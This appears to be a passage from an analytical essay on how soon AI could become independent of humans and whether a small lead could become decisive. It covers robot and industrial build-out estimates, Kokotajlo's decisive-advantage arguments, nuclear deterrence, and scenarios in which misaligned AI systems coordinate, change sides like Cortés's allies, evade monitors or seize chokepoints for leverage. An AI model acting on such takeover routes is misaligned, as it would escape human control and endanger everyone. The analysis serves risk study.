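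Byrnes expects the AI to succeed because a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's, which people have designed for low cost. The AI could draw circuits with electron beams instead of using extreme ultraviolet machines. Electron-beam tools are much easier to build and draw finer detail, but they are so slow that a large output would take millions of them. Human firms would never pay for that many, but an AI with no competitors could accept it. The AI would still need pure materials and vacuum equipment, so his argument removes the need for one of the hardest machines but doesn't show that the rest would be easy.

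Byrnes's thought experiment separates independence from use more completely than the other cases do. The necessary chips and solar panels already exist in huge numbers, and people bought them for other purposes. An AI that needed only one chip to do a person's work could become able to outlast humanity before it had a measurable share of any industry. But it would have to be far more efficient than today's AI and control robots well enough to do skilled repairs. If that efficiency comes gradually, people may first see AI that needs a thousand chips to do a person's work, then a hundred.

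### What AI could survive and what it controls

A sudden change in what AI could survive may not change how much control it has over the world. If a robot population goes from replacing 95 per cent of itself to replacing 105 per cent, its owners can still switch the robots off. Likewise, the AI in Byrnes's thought experiment could outlast humanity, but anyone could have unplugged its solar panel while people were still alive.

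An AI could also gain power over people suddenly while still depending on them to survive. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow down AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. One of his examples is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. To survive without people, an AI would have to cover every necessary task, including the repair of its own power supply. But it might be able to pressure people by seizing only one system they could not do without, while still relying on human technicians for electricity.

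## How long the physical build-out would take

Unless AI finds an alternative to ordinary industry, it will depend on people at least until someone has built enough robots, along with factories and power plants that robots can run. This build-out would be hard to miss whether it took two years or ten. Ten years would give governments time to debate it, but a two-year build-out might be over before they agreed on a response.

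### From directed workers to robot factories

Researchers call the fast version an industrial explosion, meaning self-reinforcing growth in physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide it into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. AI first directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can correct them as they work. Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Finally, very small machines do the building, and growth speeds up again because they are quicker to make than large ones.

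Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying three guesses. Closer direction might make the average worker twice as productive, better planning might make the average firm three times as productive, and displaced office workers might double the number of people doing manual work.

Tenfold looks too high. Davidson earlier estimated that unlimited thinking, with today's equipment and technology, would raise output only about fourfold. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, also expects much less from better management. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top gets about 50 per cent more from its inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the gap between strong and weak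 plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Much of the rest reflects prices, location and measurement errors.

Whatever its size, this first gain would not make AI any less dependent on humans, because more people than before would be doing the physical work.

For the second stage, Forethought tentatively puts the initial doubling time for robots at about a year. One of its two methods compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of new equipment a year, the stock of equipment can double in a year. American manufacturers in 2022 added value equal to about half their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they think very capable AI could run the same factories two to four times as productively.

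The other method is to calculate how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would earn back its cost in five months. But rapid growth would require new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming AI would replace the human thinking that now goes into making robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that outside investors could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' earnings alone would allow.

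The corrections in both methods are rough guesses about as large as the answer itself. The note's appendix also gives a longer figure, "a few years", for robots in the real world. One to three years is probably a fair reading of this evidence.

Physical growth would also start later than software growth. Developers can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as they have trained it, but the first few million good robots would take years to make. AI can already learn how people do office work from documents and recordings, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. Robots also improve more slowly. Algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, and Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take one to four years. AI could therefore be far more capable than any human scientist while people still did nearly all the world's physical work.

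The doubling time should shrink as manufacturers gain experience. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot population, and each of the first three takes a year. The next three would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that would take nine months. The robot population would grow about 500-fold in five and a quarter years, and nearly all of the new robots would be built in the last two and a quarter years.

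### Binder's input-output calculation

An estimate that uses a single price for all machinery can't show which parts are missing. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts instead from what each industry needs from every other. The American government publishes this in input-output tables, which show, for example, how much electricity and ore aluminium smelters buy. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his figure was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

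Once machines can replace workers, the economy can produce everything production needs, including robots. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

Suppose there are only two industries, machinery and electricity. To make $100 of machinery a year, the machinery industry needs $100 of machines and $25 of electricity. Generating that electricity takes another $50 of machines. So $150 of machines produce $100 of new machines a year. If a tenth of the stock wears out annually, $15 of the new machines replace what is lost, and $85, or 57 per cent of the stock, is left for growth. New machines start work as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles in about 1.2 years.

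The economy can grow this fast only if a third of its machines are in power plants. If just $10 of the $150 of machines were in power plants, they would generate $5 of electricity, enough to make $20 of machinery. After replacements, the stock would grow by only 3 per cent that year. New machines would have to go to power plants until the shortage ended.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation becomes

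x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. A records the goods that each industry uses up, B the equipment and buildings it must hold, and D the part of these that it must replace each year. Von Neumann's rate is the value of g at which some workable mix of industries satisfies the equation. Consumers do not appear in it, because at the maximum rate they get nothing.

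Binder applied this to the most recent tables, which are from 2017 and cover 402 American industries. A fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output roughly every year. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how this doubling time changes as the model becomes more realistic. The doubling times below are for plants that run day and night, and each row includes the costs from the rows above it.

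| Cost added to the model | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years |
| Goods and services for consumers | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference here because they are a small part of what a growing economy has to build. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises only to 1.5 years.

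Delays matter more when growth would otherwise be faster. In a simple model from the third part of the series, an economy that would grow at rate k without delays actually grows at rate g, where

g = k × e^(−gT)

and T is the time in years between making a piece of equipment and putting it to work. If k is 0.8 and there is no delay, the economy doubles in about 10 months. With a two-year delay it takes 22 months. Better technology that doubled k would cut this only to 15 months, although without the delay it would cut 10 months to five.

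Most large factories take a year or two to build. Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months. A robot economy also wouldn't need offices or driver's cabs, and could go back to older methods that use more labour and less equipment. With changes like these, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

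### Starting from today's economy

Growth would be much slower at first because today's economy has the wrong mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery would rise from about 1 per cent of American output to 17 per cent, and construction from about 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent.

Binder models this change in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In the model, electricity is the slowest of the important industries to expand, because power plants need a lot of equipment and the industry is already large. It takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Over the first few years, the number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions.

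These years would look like an investment boom. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would push up the prices of physical goods. The boom would be obvious, but factory employment might rise while it lasted, and many people might take that as a sign that AI still depended on them.

In a simpler version of the model, a small start delays the boom by only about seven years. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of national output into automated industry each year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1 per cent. If the automated sector doubled every 1.2 years, it would be about a hundredth of the size of the rest of the economy eight years before matching it. In the United States, that would already be an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. On this path, the world would have several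 years of warning from industrial statistics alone.

Binder also argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not stop the growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Binder expects the last tasks to have been automated by then.

The arithmetic is right if any worker can do the remaining task. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, an economic paper on physical bottlenecks, treats each skill as having its own limited supply. If the last task is repairing the machines in a chip plant, laid-off accountants can't help until they are trained. In the weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti, one slow task can hold back everything else. So production could grow at most twentyfold before the last task is automated, and it might grow much less.

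Even if Binder is right, such an economy would still depend on people for that last task. This supports the optimists' view, because a huge and visible build-out could come well before AI could manage without people.

Chip making could also slow the build-out. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader doubted that extra spending could quickly expand an industry so complex, with such long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that expanding the industry further could make up for the long lead times. But Binder had not studied the question in detail, and agreed that growth could suffer if AI workers needed a thousand times the computing power assumed in the model.

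All these results describe what happens once AI can do any remote job at a competitive cost. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI was not close to that. The model also assumes that such an AI could control robots well enough to replace manual workers, that a robot would cost about $30,000, that the robots' owners would reinvest much of what the robots produced, and that regulators could not delay the work for long. Binder thinks that if one country banned the robots, another would build them and grow rich. However, neighbouring countries have sometimes all restricted a profitable technology.

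### What delivery robots and taxis suggest

Lee's doubts are mostly about the step that Binder's model assumes. In his debate with Cotra, he describes visiting a university campus about six years earlier to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed too much maintenance for a business with thin margins.

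Lee recalls that ten years ago, the driverless taxi company Waymo had software that handled about 99 per cent of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. The technology now works, but Waymo still needs years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. Lee expects humanoid robots to follow a similar path. He thinks that once someone has a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, it will take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

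He does not think such a prototype exists. Robots can already dance, which is hard for people, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object with just enough force. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that developers lack the data to train robots in the skills of human hands, because nobody has the sensors to record what those hands feel. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for what their cameras miss.

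Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do, and says the same was true of driverless cars. Binder agrees, and points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work when a person controls them, but they leave open whether a robot could do it cheaply for years without breaking.

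Binder's figures show how long a robot must last to pay for itself. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees, who would cost $280,000 a year, so it must last about six weeks. One that wore out in a week, like the robot in Lee's example, would be far too expensive, while one that lasted a year would be a bargain. A weekly repair costing $5,000 would use up nearly all the savings in wages. This assumes that the robot works as well as a person, and a clumsier one would have to last longer.

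Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters would be right to extend the trend in robot production, as they do for solar panels, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes quite predictable once it has started to grow, but said repair costs do not follow the same kind of curve. He also conceded that hands might matter less than he had suggested, because people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs if robots were clumsy but very cheap and reliable.

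### Robot production in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two worldwide counts, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's count of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a worldwide count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments above 40,000.

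Shipments are growing very fast, whichever count is right. IDC's figure is more than five times that of a year earlier, so shipments doubled about every five months. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000.

*Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed to make a million robots a year. The line is still far from full speed, but at that rate it would take less than three days to match the world's sales of full-size humanoids in 2025.

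Demand is less certain. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that production has run ahead of proven demand and that the robots must now prove reliable and cheap enough, which is much the same test as Lee's. Palihapitiya also cites Anthropic research that found robots of any kind are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of American working time. Forethought reports that the world's stock of robots, most of them specialised industrial machines, most recently took six years to double.

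In a simple extrapolation, the length of the build-out depends heavily on the doubling time. If manufacturers start at 10,000 humanoid robots a year and aim for ten million, production must grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings.

| Years from the start | Made per year, doubling every year | Made per year, doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
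| 4 | 160,000 | 2.6 million |
| 5 | 320,000 | 10 million |
| 8 | 2.6 million | already past 10 million |
| 10 | 10 million | already past 10 million |

In late 2026, production is nearer 50,000 robots a year. It would reach ten million a year around early 2034 if it doubled every year, or in 2030 if it doubled every six months. In the slower case, manufacturers would by then have made about 20 million robots in total. If each could do the work of four people, they could replace the tens of millions of workers Cotra thinks AI now needs.

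That condition is very uncertain, since today's robots can't do most of those jobs. The recent doubling time also comes from a tiny base and from buyers who are still experimenting. Still, the slower path gives more warning than the table might suggest. Three years before production reached ten million a year, factories would already be making more than a million a year, and people would see the robots at work if there was work for them to do.

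### Forecasts, and how each would look from outside

In January 2026, Cotra called self-sufficient AI plausible within five to ten years, and in the debate with Lee she said it was more likely than not within ten, or by about 2036. Where her recent forecasts have been wrong, they have been too cautious. Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) notes that by March she thought AI was already starting to meet predictions she had made in January, though that is stronger evidence about software than about robots.

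If Cotra is right and AI takes the route through robots, robot production should be in the millions by the early 2030s, and chip plants, mines and power stations should need fewer and fewer people per unit of output. She has said she would expect everything to take longer if automation did not take over more of these industries. The other route she considers, through tiny self-copying machines, would give little warning of this kind.

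Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, or about 2076, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. In his scenario, people would keep working alongside specialised machines, and for decades this would look like ordinary industrial progress from outside. Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The 2026 shipments are some evidence of this kind, but they would be stronger evidence if the buyers were using the robots to replace workers.

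Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, falls between them, though on a slightly different question. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil expects robots to do simple physical jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, and doubts that AI can improve enormously on a fixed stock of chips within the next three years. If that is right, AI progress would come with new data centres and power plants, and people would have more than a decade to watch robots move from laundry to harder work.

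Patel expects much faster progress in software. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. This forecast is about expertise and does not cover when AI could run mines or chip plants. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel adds that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and expects narrow progress in AI research first, with general ability following within about a year. For most of that year, an outsider would see little change in factories or even offices. If expert-level AI could also control robots, Binder's build-out could begin around 2030, and electricity production would double by about 2034.

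Christiano allows for a still shorter timetable, with one chance in three that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Even Binder's fastest build-out from today's economy takes longer than a year, so such an AI would still need people to run its power plants and make its chips.

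## Whether a small lead can become a decisive one

The speed of the build-out determines when AI could survive without people, but AI might be able to defeat people before then, just as an army can win a war with weapons it could never manufacture. The fourth premise, that no takeover is possible until independence is nearly complete, therefore needs some reason to think that nobody will gain an overwhelming lead earlier. Many people argue that continuity prevents such a lead, because if capability rises smoothly, several rivals will always be close behind the leader and can combine against it.

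### Smooth changes in strength

Bostrom calls a lead big enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage." A government or an AI with such a lead could choose never to use it, out of caution or principle, or could try to use it and fail.

The advantage depends on strength relative to everyone else. If every army becomes ten times as powerful in a year, none gains on the others. If one army improves slightly faster than the others for a decade, the balance of power shifts in its favor even though capability rises smoothly throughout.

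Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes relative strength with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare themselves. If d is one side's rating minus the other's, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point lead gives a 91 per cent chance of winning. Kokotajlo guesses that Germany was about 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939. He also guesses that the Axis powers were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined in 1941, which would have given them a 15 per cent chance.

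Suppose a challenger starts 400 points behind and gains 100 points a year. Its chance of winning a war rises from 9 per cent to 24 per cent after two years, 50 after four, 76 after six and 91 after eight. This rise is gradual, but a challenger that waited for good odds could stay peaceful for eight years and then win.

Some advantages have a sharper threshold. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, discusses military traps, in which a move looks attractive unless a planner examines its consequences far enough ahead. If the danger appears only at the eleventh decision, a planner who can look eleven decisions ahead will see it, but one who can look only ten ahead will miss it. A small improvement in planning could therefore let one side set a class of traps that the other can't avoid.

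An AI might also need only a modest edge in one kind of attack, such as biological warfare, if defences against that attack were weak. Sotala makes this argument in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, but adds that the attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards. An AI might still take the risk if it expected people to destroy it anyway. For an AI that still depends on people, the useful advantages are mostly those that leave its suppliers alive and working.

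### A 30-year lead at industrial speed

Christiano has described the future he expects as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this in his 2019 essay and argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks a 30-year lead would have been enough during the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter aircraft could shoot down fighters from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. No country was ever that far ahead of all the others, which is why none took over the world.

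If progress is 10 times as fast as in the industrial era, three years should bring as much change as 30 did then. At 100 times the speed, that should take just under four months. Leads of this length are common between technology companies. Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet" early in the acceleration, using everyone else's published research while hiding their own, and living on money from investors or governments for about five years. Even if leaks cut a one-year lead to six months, the leader would be 5 to 50 years ahead by industrial-era standards. (Kokotajlo wrote 15 to 150, which seems to be a slip.) He put the chance that some project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

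Kokotajlo expected secrets to last because spies and leakers would not become 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy than inside one company.

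A better design brings a lasting lead only if rivals can't quickly build it too, which weakens the naval example. Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906 and made every older battleship obsolete, including its own. But Germany already had the shipyards to build a comparable ship, and launched one two years later.

### Why leads shrink when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in years in his argument.

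Suppose public research produces 100 ideas a year, and one project has 300 that nobody else knows. Its rivals need three years to catch up. If public research becomes ten times as fast, they need less than four months.

| Pace of public research | Ideas per year | Value of 300 secret ideas | Lead needed for a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
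| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years |

A decisive lead is 3,000 ideas however fast progress is, so this project always has a tenth of the lead it needs. Faster progress makes a lead of any given length more powerful, but it also shortens the lead. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout the acceleration would be almost as hard as extending one from three years to 30 during the twentieth century.

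The original argument still works if every project keeps all its ideas secret, because each follower then repeats the leader's path a few years later. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a three-year lead would stay at three years until progress was fast enough to make it decisive. Public research changes this because it helps both projects equally.

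The leader's share of new research therefore matters a lot. Suppose the leader starts with 300 secret ideas and hides everything it discovers, while public research produces another 2,000 ideas as its pace rises tenfold.

| Leader's share of all new ideas | Secret ideas afterwards | Lead at the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | Under 4 months |
| 10% | 522 | 6 months |
| 30% | 1,157 | 14 months |
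| 57% | About 3,000 | About 3 years |

A leader that does a tenth of the world's research loses most of its lead, and it has to do more than half to keep all of it. If the pace then levels off, the lead starts to grow again. With a 30 per cent share, the leader gains about 430 secret ideas a year and reaches 3,000 after a little over four years, provided nothing leaks.

Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during such an acceleration, and that leads this long are reasonably common today. He also thinks that in a takeoff lasting several years, a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the example, a company with that share would need either a larger head start or several years of good secrecy.

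### Companies, countries and trading blocs

Christiano told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He thinks a company is much less likely to manage it, because a company that refuses to sell its discoveries earns less than its competitors and can buy fewer chips. In a booming economy, even rich backers would soon have much less money than the people investing in its rivals. This is less of a problem for a government, which can raise money by taxing the growing economy.

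Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already go for years without making a profit. He imagined a company gaining control of the US government from within, probably after its own AI had gained control of the company. He never expected a company to fight the United States.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could win through economic growth alone. When countries grow at the same constant rate, the larger ones stay ahead by the same proportion. But if an economy can turn output into more AI workers and robots, growth may keep getting faster, and a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

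Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, Y its size after t years, and k a constant that sets the pace. If k is 0.05, an economy of size 2 starts by growing at 10 per cent a year and an economy of size 1 at 5 per cent. After five years the larger is three times the size of the smaller, and after nine years it is eleven times the size, although both have grown smoothly.

Trade makes it much harder for a single country to turn a small lead into a decisive one. Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy, so the United States, with about 25 per cent of world output, could not outgrow a bloc containing the other 75 per cent. To do that, it would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks, based on Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, that AI might raise the American share to about 70 per cent. It also notes that the United States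 and its allies together already have more than half.

Even with more than half, the leader would have to stop its technology from spreading. Competitors can train their models on the outputs of any AI they can pay to use and take apart any robot they can buy. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have a strong incentive to sell their services abroad. Forethought thinks a country could probably block this only through a large, well-coordinated effort.

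A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that secrecy will become much easier once AIs do the research, because no human researcher would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thinks that even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. Such secrecy is plausible for research done inside a data centre, but it assumes that the AIs don't leak secrets and that outsiders don't learn much from the products.

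The figures for a single company support Christiano's doubts. Forethought values the world's productive equipment and buildings at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would have to double in size nine times to pass that. To do so within a nine-month lead over its rivals, it would have to double every month. That is far faster than the yearly doubling Forethought expects at first, though Forethought later thought such growth more plausible if AI software had first improved far beyond human level.

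*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulated competition between a leading and a following bloc under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs, technology spread quickly enough for the follower to catch up. In others, wider use of AI produced data and money for better AI, and once this feedback passed a threshold, even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This could happen even if AI did not improve itself. Followers did much better if they responded while the gap was still small. The model assumes that AI remains under its owners' control, so it applies more directly to rivalry between countries than to a takeover by AI.

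### Cortés, and Germany in 1910

Kokotajlo's second argument is that past conquerors often needed much less than a 30-year lead. He notes that by 1700, about 150 years before world economic growth really picked up, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia.

His best-known example is Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire in about two years. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, another of Kokotajlo's essays, estimates that Cortés began the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. At most about one in 80 of Cortés's fighters was Spanish.

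Most of the strength that defeated the Aztecs was in Mexico before Cortés arrived. The people of Tlaxcala, who sheltered him, were already thinking about rebelling. The balance of power changed when existing armies changed sides, which can happen much faster than building a new army. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

Smallpox also killed many people on all sides, and some critics think disease explains most of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo replies that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time without the help of disease. By contrast, Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons in the 1850s, but it modernised and kept its independence. Such a technological lead is sometimes enough for conquest, but the outcome also depends on how divided the defenders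 are and how well they understand the threat.

In his most dramatic example, Kokotajlo guesses that if the Germany of 1939 had travelled back to 1910, it would have been 400 points stronger than the whole world. One reader objected that Germany would quickly have run short of supplies, because its reserves of fuel and ammunition were too small for a long campaign and the Russia of 1910 could not have provided what the Soviet Union sold it in 1939. Kokotajlo thought Germany could seize western Europe's industry and reorganise within a year or two. The reader answered that factories of that period could not make enough fuel or good enough steel, so the tanks would stop. Kokotajlo accepted that this might be right.

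An AI that still depended on people would face the same problem if the fighting closed the plants that supplied it. A decisive advantage has to last until the winner can keep its suppliers working or replace them.

### Nuclear deterrence and coalitions

A head start would matter more in an industrial explosion than it does today. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival. With today's doubling time of about 25 years, the same head start means producing only 6 per cent more. If production doubled every six months, it would mean producing 16 times as much. A fourfold advantage in weapons production would probably win a long conventional war.

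Even a large economic lead might not bring world domination. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this argument in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. They think AI could give one country complete dominance only if it removed other countries' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (their second-strike capability).

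An attacker could try to destroy every enemy weapon at once, cut the communications used to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles. AI might help with all three. It could combine data from thousands of sensors to find submarines, for example, or search satellite images for mobile launchers.

An attack would have to succeed almost completely, since one surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten rises to 90 per cent. If the country also has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of those, the chance of complete success falls to 33 per cent.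 In practice the chances would not be independent, because one mistaken assumption could spoil the whole attack.

Nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real target. A leader would have to risk the country on an AI's judgment that it had found every weapon and identified every decoy. Defenders could respond with cheap measures such as covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers and playing recorded submarine sounds underwater. Winter-Levy also points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, and that its technological superiority did not bring victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

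Rapid progress could weaken these protections. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could undermine the certainty of retaliation that has restrained great powers since the late 1950s. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on underwater detection tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the United States had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines.

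Winter-Levy accepts that AI could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability" if it improved faster than countries could adapt. Rivals would notice new sensors across the ocean, but they might not notice better software for analysing data that a country already collected. Still, armies take a long time to test new systems and change their plans, so a laboratory breakthrough would not immediately produce a usable first strike.

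A country that expects to fall permanently behind may also attack before the leading country is ready. Pruet and colleagues argue that it has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but much more reason if a rival might suddenly gain a decisive advantage. The possibility of attack gives the leading country a reason to limit its ambitions, but also makes war more likely.

Weaker countries or companies could instead unite against the leader, as most of the world did against the Axis. Kokotajlo doubts they would do so reliably, because the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the first but rarely unite to do it. An AI coalition would also have to share research among its members without letting the leader obtain it. And if a coalition did overtake everyone else, its own AI might gain a decisive advantage.

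### AI systems with many owners

These limits mostly concern one country or company trying to dominate the others. Misaligned AI systems with many different owners might be able to act together, even if no owner was ahead. In his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems joining a new coalition and launching something like a coup. He also thinks the most plausible disaster may resemble one of Christiano's scenarios, in which many automated systems fail at about the same time.

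Suppose ten companies each own a tenth of the world's AI capability, and AI's share of military, scientific and administrative work rises from 10 to 60 per cent over several years. Even if no company gains on any other, AI systems as a group become much stronger relative to humans. They could then change the balance of power simply by changing sides, as the cities that joined Cortés did.

Nuclear weapons would be little help against such a coalition. Its members would be running inside the companies, ministries and armies of every major power, so there would be no enemy country to threaten. Governments could attack data centres, but many of those would be their own.

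Rivalry between AI systems might protect people if some systems exposed or resisted the others. Kokotajlo warns against relying on this, because European empires conquered much of the world while fighting each other. AI systems with different goals could share an interest in weakening human control, even if they expected to compete afterwards.

Forming a coalition would still be difficult. The systems would have to find partners and agree on a plan while people monitored them, and any system they approached might report them. The partners might also disagree about what to do after winning. Copies of the same model, or models trained in very similar ways, would find this easier because each could better predict the others' behavior.

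The chance of a takeover can depend heavily on how similar the AI systems are. Suppose a takeover needs at least six of ten equally powerful systems, and each has a 30 per cent chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that six or more join is about 5 per cent. If all ten are copies that always make the same choice, it is 30 per cent. Diversity helps less when the individual systems are less trustworthy, and it can even raise the risk. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of joining, the chance that six or more join is about 85 per cent for independent systems and 70 per cent for copies.

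## Control of critical points compared with share of the economy

A group of AI systems might gain power over people by running a few things that everyone else depends on, even if they did not do most of the world's work. The five-step argument relies on AI's share of the economy as a guide to its power. That guide would be badly misleading if a small part of the economy could halt much of the rest.

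A chokepoint is an input, facility or decision that much else depends on and nobody can replace quickly. Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold or damage something that others need. A chokepoint gives leverage only to someone who can close it, and only until others find a substitute.

### Small inputs and large losses

Economists have a standard reason for judging a sector by its size. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that in an economy with efficient markets, a small change in one sector affects total output in proportion to that sector's sales:

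change in output (%) = (sector's sales / GDP) × change in sector's productivity (%)

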